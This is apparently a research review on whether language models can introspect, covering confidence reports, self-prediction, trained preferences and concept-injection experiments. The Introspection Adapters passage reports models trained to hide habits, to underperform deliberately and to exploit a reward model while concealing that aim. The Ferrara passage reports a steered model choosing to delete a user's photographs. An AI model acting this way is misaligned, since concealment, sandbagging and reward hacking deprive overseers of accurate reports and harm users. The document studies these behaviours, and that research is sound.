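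The model was more confident in an answer when it appeared in the model's own turn, which would not happen if it answered "How sure are you?" just by considering whether the answer was true. This bias is hard to defend as the reasonable trust people place in answers they have already worked out, because the researchers put all four options of each multiple-choice question in the model's turn, including ones it would never have chosen. The extra confidence also made calibration worse.

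### Where the confidence comes from

Despite these distortions, the confidence a model reports seems to draw on an internal state formed before anyone asks for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B, which had to state its confidence without reasoning in writing. The model's internal state at the line break directly after its answer already represented confidence, which would not be expected if the model computed confidence only on request. When the researchers replaced this state with one from a low-confidence answer, the model reported lower confidence, although the question and answer in the text were the same. Replacing it with the state from another high-confidence answer had no such effect.

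So the model assesses its answer as it produces it, stores the result, and reads it out later, which makes its report grounded. The stored assessment contains more than the probabilities of the words in the answer, and Kumaran and colleagues describe it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That description suits the outward-looking account rather well, because judging how well "Nissan" answers a question about the Infiniti QX still means judging something about cars. A person following Byrne's rule CONFIDENCE also works out how sure she is from the credentials of her belief.

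It is less clear that a model knows anything about its own reliability that an outsider couldn't learn. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of three smaller models to predict whether each would answer a question correctly. Classifiers using a different model's states usually did about as well. But the models got mostly the same questions right and wrong, so predicting one model's success largely predicted another's. On questions where they differed, using a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics. This makes sense, since whether a model has memorised a fact depends on that model, while a hard proof is hard for all of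 them. This advantage was found in classifiers, though, and a model's reports about itself might not draw on the same information.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its experiments compared a model's explanation of its own answer with an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. This could happen without the model inspecting its internal states, because a model that explains its answer by reasoning about the subject again will tend to mention the considerations that led to the answer.

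A model's statement "I believe that p" is therefore at most about as good evidence of what it believes as its answer to the question whether p. A stated degree of confidence is evidence that the model holds one answer more firmly than another, but the number needs correcting for the model's tendency to overstate or understate its confidence. Neither kind of report is much evidence of whether the model will still hold the belief a few sentences later.

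Researchers can also avoid reports altogether and test what a model does with its beliefs. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. Many of the models tended to pass on questions they had earlier got wrong, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. In another game, he told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model can succeed by using the transparency method to recover its belief, which means considering the question afresh and noticing which answer comes up, and then choosing another answer. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than when told only that their first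 reply had been lost, though the effect was modest.

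## Language models' reports about their preferences

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on thousands of choices between flats, all favouring small flats with low ceilings, and a user then asks what kind of flat it wants. If the chatbot follows Byrne's rule DES, it considers what makes a flat desirable and reports wanting that. Most of the text it learned from praises space and high ceilings, so it may say it wants a large flat and then choose a small one, just as people can judge something desirable without wanting it.

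For ordinary preferences, DES would usually give the right answer. A model that has read a great deal about flats will probably choose the ones people praise and also say that it prefers them. Agreement between its words and its choices then reveals little about whether it knows its own preferences. Researchers learn more by giving a model preferences that it couldn't guess from common opinion. (A preference here is a lasting tendency to choose some things over others, which may fall short of a desire if models have no desires at all.)

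### How a report could match a choice

Training that changes what a model chooses may also give it a stored description of itself, such as the sentence "I prefer small flats". Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, point out that such a model would still report the preference if the preference suddenly disappeared. They call this causal bypassing, because the training produces an accurate report that isn't caused by the state it describes.

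Alternatively, the model may simulate its choice by working out internally which flat it would pick and then describing the result. Or part of the network may respond directly to the state that drives the choices, much as Nichols and Stich's mechanism copies a desire from the desire box.

Simulation comes closest to what Dretske had in mind. The model considers two flats, its preference determines which one it would choose, and it infers from this that it wants that flat. Like the pressure gauge, it has an advantage over an observer because it is in the state that it reports. The inference assumes that the model wants what it would choose, and Byrne's guest at the tedious dinner shows that this can be false. Shimamura's method, on which people learn what they want by asking what they would do, is much the same. DES would also suit Dretske, provided that what the model represents as desirable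 also steers its choices. A mechanism that read the preference directly could give equally accurate and grounded reports, but it would be the kind of inner sense that Dretske rejected. A model with only a stored description would neither consider the flats nor respond to its preference, so its report wouldn't satisfy Dretske or his opponents.

### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether language models can predict their own replies. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) to answer questions about replies they would give, such as whether their next number in a sequence would be even, or whether they would choose the option that brings in more money. The models were trained on 30,000 examples and then tested on kinds of prompts that hadn't appeared in this training. They couldn't reason in writing.

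The researchers also trained a second model on the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, was correct about Llama only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent when predicting GPT-4o. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

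Song and colleagues object that two models trained on different data differ in many ways, which could produce this advantage without introspection. Another of Binder's experiments avoids that problem by comparing one model's self-predictions with its behaviour before and after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how GPT-4o answered other questions. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although the researchers hadn't retrained it to predict itself.

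A stored description would have gone out of date, so this result favours simulation, which Binder and colleagues also suggest. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" could internally reach "Fuji" and then report "u". Simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model can't compute a whole review in the moment before answering. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent.

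A model that can predict its own choices may still not know its preferences. It might correctly predict that it will choose the more profitable option without knowing whether it cares about money or just tends to pick the option listed first.

### Tendencies that nobody described

Jan Betley and colleagues asked models about broader tendencies in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on choices between a gamble and a safer option, without saying which option was risky. When asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, a model trained to gamble answered "Risk-seeking". Models trained to write code with security flaws described their code as insecure.

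Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on open models. To change the models as little as possible, they trained only a small set of added parameters in a single layer. Their gambling model described itself correctly every time. For example, they told it that they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and it correctly said which way. Their coding model described itself correctly 85 per cent of the time. They also trained a model to play a game in which it had to get the other person to say a secret word without saying it first. When asked what it wanted the person to say, it answered correctly 56 or 66 per cent of the time, depending on the word.

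Common opinion wouldn't lead a model to call its own code insecure, so DES in its simplest form can't explain these answers. But Betley and colleagues said it was unclear whether the tendency to write insecure code caused the model's report or the same training caused both.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked inside a model trained on the gambling task. The training worked much like adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state. They also trained such a vector on the choices alone, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and the model gave the matching self-description. For a model trained to avoid risk, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Bozoukov and colleagues obtained similar results for insecure code and for the secret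 word.

These findings make a separate stored description less likely, because one small change produces both the choice and the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) is mainly about whether models notice concepts that researchers inject into them, but it also treats the vector result as a sign that an introspective mechanism is partly responsible. Alternatively, the vector may make the idea of caution more prominent in everything the model does, so that the model favours both the safe lottery and the word "cautious". The report would still be grounded, since it would change if the vector did, but the model might not distinguish its own caution from caution in general. Asking the model how cautious other people are would help to separate these explanations.

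Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for gambling and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and concluded that models have no general representation of self-awareness. That conclusion seems too strong. If each vector encodes a tendency, and a mechanism the model already had puts tendencies into words, the vectors should differ even though the mechanism is the same.

The models reported tendencies simple enough to describe in one word. Wang and colleagues trained a model to gamble only if the prompt contained a certain trigger. It learned the behaviour almost perfectly, but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger.

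### Preferences chosen at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder test by asking for numbers. They invented 100 shoppers, most of them named after fictional characters, and gave each one something to choose. Macbeth chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of item had five features, such as a flat's ceiling height, and for each character the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character then chose whichever option had the higher score:

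> score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each w is the weight of a feature and each x is how much of that feature the option has, on a common scale. A negative weight on ceiling height means that Macbeth likes low ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples never stated how heavily the characters weighed each feature. The researchers then had the models make new choices for the characters and estimated the weights behind them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. These weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see any of their choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they would weigh each feature.

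| Correlation between reported weights and weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, compared with the fine-tuned models' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the fine-tuned models | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports about new characters with no assigned weights | 0.46 | 0.40 |
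| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports are a baseline for guessing from common opinion, and they were hardly better than chance. So the fine-tuned models had learned something that they could report. But a correlation of 0.54 is moderate, and the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues accept that the fine-tuning may have given the models a disposition to state the right weights without introspection, and they don't claim that the models introspected. Simulating a single choice wouldn't explain the result, because it would reveal which flat Macbeth prefers but not that ceiling height counts three times as much as natural light. A model could get further by taking one feature at a time and considering whether more of it would make a flat better for him. That would be a version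 of DES in which training had changed what the model represents as desirable.

Another difficulty is that the prompts ask the model to imagine being Macbeth. Training may have given it a belief that Macbeth likes low ceilings, which it uses both to choose for him and to report how much weight he gives ceiling height. A biographer could do the same while preferring high ceilings herself. The model's reports would then be accurate and even grounded, but they would come from a belief about a character rather than a desire of the model's own. Betley's experiments come closer to testing self-knowledge of a preference, since the gambling model answers as itself.

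### Choosing well before reporting well

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used the same kind of characters to study when accurate reports appear and what produces them. They trained open Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on choices alone. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest learned to report its new preferences accurately, and only late in training. Early on, its choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its choices at about 0.25. After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

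Before this training, the large model's reports matched its choices moderately well, presumably because both reflected common sense. Training then changed the choices, and the reports took much longer to catch up. This delay would be expected if the model at first kept reporting what people generally find desirable. But that doesn't explain why the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up opposite to their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues also leave unexplained. The delay also didn't occur in Google's Gemma 4 31B, where accurate reports either developed together with the choices or didn't develop.

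To find out where the preferences were stored, the researchers removed the trained parameters from one layer after another. In the 64-layer model, the version that reported accurately depended on layers five or six places earlier than the version that didn't. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model that hadn't learned to report accurately, and its reports improved markedly. Training only the later layers didn't have this effect, so the improvement wasn't just a result of training fewer parameters. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model already has mechanisms for putting things into words, and that these can use a preference only if it is stored early enough in the network.

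In their last experiment, the researchers tested whether choices and reports had a shared cause. They taught the early and late versions of the large model the preferences of one new character at a time, which gave 32 matched pairs. All the models chose well, but only those built on the late version reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured the overlap on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The overlap averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. They also kept only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect.

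This is the best evidence so far against a stored description that plays no part in choosing. However, every accurate reporter in the comparison came from the late version, so some of the difference could reflect longer training rather than accuracy. Among characters within the early version, overlap and accuracy were only weakly correlated, at about 0.2. Some accurate reporters also had little overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be correct confabulators, which give the right answer for the wrong reason.

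The overlap doesn't distinguish simulation from a direct reading, because both would use the state that drives the choice. There is weak evidence that the large model works out its reports in some way. When the researchers let it reason in writing before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, even when its immediate reports were poor. It may have imagined some choices and noticed what decided them, although this evidence comes from a single training run. The overlap is also consistent with the suspicion about Macbeth, since a belief about a character's tastes could be used in both tasks.

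### Training models to report

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed a way to make language models' reports about their preferences more trustworthy. They saw little reason to take a model's statement "I want a glass of water" as evidence of a desire. They suggested training models on checkable questions about themselves, such as whether they know the answer to a question, whether they wrote a given text, or which part of a prompt influenced them most. If a model then did well on new kinds of checkable questions, it might also apply the concept of desire to itself correctly. As a control, they would train another model only on similar questions about the world and compare how often the two models claimed to have desires.

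Plunkett and colleagues' later experiments support part of this proposal. Training on correct reports for half of the characters made the models more accurate about the other half. It also made them more accurate about new characters whose preferences they had to supply themselves, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The trained models came close to the best result for people, a correlation of about 0.8. But the models chose for Jean Valjean according to their own ideas of what would suit him, so this is also where DES would work best. Binder and colleagues had found no consistent improvement on less closely related tests of self-knowledge.

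Rewarding a model for correct answers can also teach it to produce them without using the state in question. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that after ordinary training of this kind, models reported signals such as the activity of individual neurons well under normal conditions but poorly when researchers altered the signals directly. Adding altered cases to the training removed most of the problem. Researchers can apply this remedy to a preference only after finding the state that drives the model's choices.

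In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) raises a deeper doubt about whether training models on checkable questions improves their reports about desires. Geiping trained models to report facts such as which of their specialised sub-networks had processed a given word. These facts don't depend on what the model reports, and an observer with full access to the model can check them. According to Geiping, most of Perez and Long's training questions are about facts of this sort, but their questions about desires aren't. A model could therefore learn to answer the checkable questions without getting any better at answering those about desires.

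Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, apply similar training to the practical problem of finding out what habits a model has picked up. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits, such as playing down fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of added parameters that makes each copy describe its own habit, and attached it to models that weren't used in its training. In one test, 56 models with hidden habits had been further trained not to admit to them. An automated investigator that could use the adapter identified the habit 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best method.

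Simulation is an unlikely explanation here, since a model that is asked only a general question about its unusual characteristics would have to imagine many conversations before tidal pools came up. Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out information that the model already has, because even a single steering vector works reasonably well. That information might be a stored description or the state underlying the habit, and they don't claim that the adapter produces introspection in Binder's sense. The adapter also makes models report habits they don't have. When a model had learned to underperform deliberately, the adapter led it to say so in 33 per cent of answers, but it led a model that had not learned this to make the same claim in about 16 per cent.

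One of their test models is especially relevant to desire. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. The model reported 2 of its 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it. But it never reported that it was aiming for high scores, the goal that tied the habits together. A person who noticed 16 such habits in herself could ask what desire would explain them, as Lawlor's Katherine does.

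## Whether language models detect changes in their own internal states

A model's accurate report of a trained preference may come from a description it learned in the same training. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a model's internal state during a conversation and immediately asking whether it notices anything, because its training could not have described a change they had only just chosen. Jack Lindsey does this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with a method called concept injection.

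### Injecting a concept

Lindsey asked a Claude model to tell him about oceans and recorded the activity in one of its layers just before it replied. He subtracted the average activity recorded the same way for many other words, which left a pattern specific to oceans, called a steering vector. He then told the model, in an unrelated conversation, that he could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials. On those trials, he added the vector to the same layer while the model read and answered the question "Do you detect an injected thought?" On control trials, he asked the same question without adding a vector.

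A strong vector for a concept such as oceans makes a model talk about that concept whatever the question, and the model could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. Lindsey therefore counted an answer as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then identified it. In one failed answer, the model denied any injection, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd.

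Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models in the experiment, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. No released Claude model reported an injection on any of 100 control trials. Some versions that Anthropic trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms, and models with only pretraining identified injected concepts no more often than they raised false alarms. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its success.

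Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The third criterion, internality, requires the state to affect the report by a route inside the model, not through text the model has already written and can reread. The models' reports in Comșa and Shanahan's elephant example fail this criterion, because the models judged their sampling temperature by reading the sentences they had written about elephants.

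The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register the state as its own before describing it. Suppose a researcher injects a representation of the word "love" into a model as it finishes the sentence "I am thinking about". The model will write "love", and the sentence may be accurate, but the model need not have registered anything about itself beforehand. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows how easily a model can succeed this way. The experimenters wrote the start of the answer, including the claim to detect a thought, and left the model to supply the word. One model's top prediction was the injected word in 49 of 101 cases, and another's was in 93 of 99.

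Lindsey asks the model whether it detects a thought, since a tendency to say "oceans" would not by itself make the model more likely to answer "yes" than "no". He accepts that this gives only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

### Knowing that, without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, can detect an anomaly in their internal states without knowing what it is. On their view, when the models name the right concept, they do so only because the injected vector makes them more likely to mention it.

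Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts and looked at the models' wrong guesses. If the models had partial access to the concept, a model with "oceans" injected might guess "rivers". Instead, 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

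Three further experiments distinguished detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When the researchers stopped adding the vector as Qwen began its answer, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. When they put the concept's name into the conversation beforehand, as though the model had said it, naming improved more than detection. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The vector apparently takes time to override the model's tendency to say "apple".

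Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, obtained a different result with models that accept images. They showed each model a blank grey image, injected a concept, and asked what it saw, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. When Gemma 3 27B detected an injected thought, it usually named the concept correctly. When the researchers used the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind, Gemma gave the exact word on 3 per cent of trials, compared with 31 per cent when asked about injected thoughts.

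This result is hard to explain if the model names a concept only because the vector pushes it to talk about that concept, since the push was the same in both cases. The result isn't decisive, because the wording of a question can change how strongly a vector affects the answer, but it suggests that Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion doesn't hold for every model. None of the other image models that followed the instructions in the comparison did better when asked about injected thoughts.

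| Model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports it and names the concept | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not listed separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
| Qwen3 235B, depending on layer | 4–54% | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, depending on layer | 4–32% | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 35% | 1 of 151 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61% | 5% | 0 of 151 |
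| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 30% | 7% | 28 of 151 |

The last three models in the table received a blank image on the injection trials. On nearly all trials without an injection, they received a picture of an object, and all of LLaVA's false alarms occurred on trials with these pictures.

The detection rates in the table probably overstate how well the models detect changes in their own states. At many layers, an injection made Qwen3 235B as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore relied on layers where it distinguished the two cases. At one of these layers, it still said on 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, but some of those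 reports may come from the same tendency to accept strange suggestions.

The models may also detect injections when they answer "no". In these cases, the middle layers of Qwen and Llama often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than on control trials, but the later layers suppressed this preference.

### An odd prompt or an odd state

Singh and colleagues, who re-tested the work on belief dominance, point out that "someone altered my internal state" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials in Lindsey's experiment. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept such as sushi and must relate everything to it, but nobody directly alters the model's internal state.

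When Gemma 3 27B could answer only that someone had injected a thought or that nobody had, it reported an injection on none of the control trials, 11 per cent of the injection trials and 48 per cent of the gaslight trials. It did much better at detecting injections in the experiment with images, so these rates depend heavily on the wording and on where researchers add the vector. Researchers then let other models answer that the prompt had manipulated them. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40 per cent of real injections as injections and 38 per cent as manipulation by the prompt.

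The two-answer result is less damaging than it looks. A prompt that repeats "You are obsessed with sushi" does put sushi into the model's internal state, and "someone injected a thought" is a fair description if the only alternative is that nothing happened. The three-answer result is more serious, because the model can read the prompt. Still, a person might notice that she can't stop thinking about sushi without knowing whether an advertisement or a hypnotist caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could fail to identify a state's source, and conclude only that the models' reports give no evidence of tracking interventions in particular.

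They also re-examined a 2025 experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, which doesn't involve injection. Ji-An's team had a model read sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her. They measured the model's internal activity along a chosen direction and sorted the sentences into two groups by the result. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Its success seemed to show that it could monitor its own activity.

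But the direction came from a probe trained to tell wrongful conduct from innocent conduct, so a model could succeed by judging the conduct. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, they got an equally real direction unrelated to morality, and the models did little better than always giving the more common label. Another version used the direction along which the model's activity varied most. Simple classifiers given only the model's initial representations of the words predicted the resulting labels at least as well as the model did.

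The original success therefore doesn't require access to internal states. The failure with shuffled labels is weaker evidence that models lack such access, because that experiment tests an arbitrary direction. A person who couldn't report the activity of a random group of her neurons might still know what she believed.

### The components behind a report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how an injection leads to a report. They listed ten words, injected a concept vector at one of them or at none, and asked the model which word they had altered. They scored only the first piece of text the model produced, so it could not rely on an earlier answer of its own. On injection trials, Qwen3 4B answered correctly 54 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 44 per cent and Gemma 3 12B 66 per cent. Guessing among the ten positions would give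 10 per cent.

These rates are for concepts that the researchers selected because the models located them well. The rates also varied with the labels on the words. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama gave false positives on 87 per cent of trials without an injection.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, the components that carry information from one place in the text to another. In each model, a set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported an injection at all. Resetting them to their normal values often made the model answer "none" although the vector was still there. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which word the model named. When the researchers gave the gate heads values from an injection at one word and the router heads values from an injection at another, the models named the router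 heads' word on 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' word on 3 to 5 per cent.

Zou and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence for Lindsey's last criterion, since information about the location doesn't turn directly into an answer. The evidence is rather weak, because a burglar alarm can have one circuit that controls whether it rings and another that lights up a room number without representing any of its own states.

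Zou and colleagues also injected random vectors of the same size, and the models reported these no more often than they reported an injection when there was none. This counts against a mechanism that responds to any large disturbance. Zou and colleagues infer that the mechanism responds to the content of the injection. This seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald, but a mechanism could respond only to meaningful patterns without identifying them, leaving the model to guess a concept such as "apple".

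### Evidence for a monitor

If models detect injections, an outward-looking method can't be the whole explanation. The conversation is the same whether or not Lindsey adds the vector, and no fact about oceans bears on whether he did, so a model following BEL would have no premise from which to infer the injection. Detection would be evidence for something like the inner scanner that Armstrong and Lycan proposed for people, though a model with such a scanner could still answer questions about its beliefs by considering the world.

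Dretske's theory of representation gives a reason to doubt that the models represent the injection as such. They would need a state with the function of indicating injections. Lindsey notes that concept injection never occurs in training, so the mechanism they use must have developed for another purpose. Its function might be, for example, to indicate that a word doesn't fit the conversation. In that case, the model has an internal signal about the text and reports it as an injected thought because the researcher has just told it about injected thoughts. That would also help explain why it confuses injections with strange prompts.

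In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for a word that came to mind as it read a sentence, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually said that it was an accident. If he had also injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say that it had meant to, and it made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to check what it said against an earlier internal state, which would help it to recognise words that a user had inserted into its replies.

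This comes closer to knowledge of an attitude than naming a concept does, because intending to say a word is different from having it in mind. But the model accepted "bread" as intended when Lindsey had only activated the concept beforehand. It may have checked only whether the content matched, much as participants in Johansson's experiments defended whichever face they were holding.

The models Lederman and Mahowald studied can detect that there is something to report but can't identify it. Dretske came to believe the reverse about people, that a person has a privileged way of knowing what she thinks but not of knowing that she thinks it. If the same mechanism applied to ordinary thoughts, a model could tell that it was thinking but would have to guess the topic.

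Some errors in the image experiments fit Dretske's view better, because the models got the content right and the kind of state wrong. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues doubled the strength of the vector, Gemma reported seeing the injected concept in the blank image on 51 per cent of trials. When they added a vector for pizza to its representation of a photograph of a zebra, it described pizzas. As with Dretske's faulty gauge, the description matched what the internal state represented, so it was wrong about the photograph but a good guide to that state. Gemma also made the opposite error. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of the images of objects, typically an association such as "temptation" for an apple.

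### What a test of beliefs and desires would need

An injected concept is neither a belief nor a desire. The vector for oceans doesn't represent anything as true of oceans, and it doesn't give the model a goal. A model that could tell seeing something from thinking about it might still confuse believing with wanting. Lindsey leaves open whether the method would work for whole propositions or for preferences, and Lederman and Mahowald suggest that knowledge of preferences may depend on other mechanisms.

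In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) comes closest to testing a desire, by injecting a state that changes what a model chooses. Earlier researchers had found a vector that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other sensations. With this vector added, Qwen2.5 32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness vector.

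Ferrara also added the vector while models carried out neutral tasks and then asked what had changed. Qwen2.5 32B never named pain in 2,880 trials. Without further training, it always answered that nothing had changed. Yet a probe could use the internal activity just before the report to tell pain from sadness almost perfectly. Keeping the vector in place while the models answered made little difference at the strength the earlier researchers had used.

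"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. In another test, the vector usually led a model to write words such as "guilty" or "worthless", and never words for physical pain. That could explain why the models didn't choose the label "pain", but not why Qwen2.5 32B said that nothing had changed. The result shows that a state can steer a model's choices, and be easy for researchers to detect, without the model reporting it.

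Ferrara used controls that a test of beliefs or desires would also need. Some trials used random vectors, scaled to disrupt the model's output as much as the pain vector did. In others, the model reread its altered answer without the vector, which showed how much it could learn from its own words. A test of beliefs or desires should also include Singh's misleading prompt and Lederman and Mahowald's question about another model.

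To test for monitoring of beliefs, researchers would have to inject a whole proposition, such as that the corner shop is shut, and check that the model acted on it, for instance by sending a customer elsewhere. Asking the model whether it believes that the shop is shut would not show that it has a monitor, because a model with the new belief could judge that the shop is shut and apply BEL. The researchers would have to ask a question whose answer doesn't follow from the shop being shut, such as whether the model's opinion has just changed.

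To test whether a model knows its attitude, the researchers would need to keep the content fixed and vary the attitude. For example, a model might represent that there is beer in the fridge as something it believes, wants or fears, and have to report which. Mentioning beer would not count as a correct answer. The researchers would first have to find what all of a model's desires have in common, apart from their objects. Goldman found that Nichols and Stich's account of the human monitor leaves the same question unanswered.

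Researchers could also test the rival methods against each other for desire. They could try to change which flats a model chooses without changing its judgments about what makes a flat desirable. A model that followed DES would still report wanting a large flat, while one that monitored its desires would report wanting a small one. But a model could also give the second answer by imagining the choice, so the researchers would have to check whether it still gave that answer when they blocked the process it uses to compare flats.

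Training might make such reports more common without making them more general. Ferrara trained small adapters that named the injected state correctly on every new task, so the information was available to report. When the injected states were new, the adapters often reported nothing or named a similar state from training.
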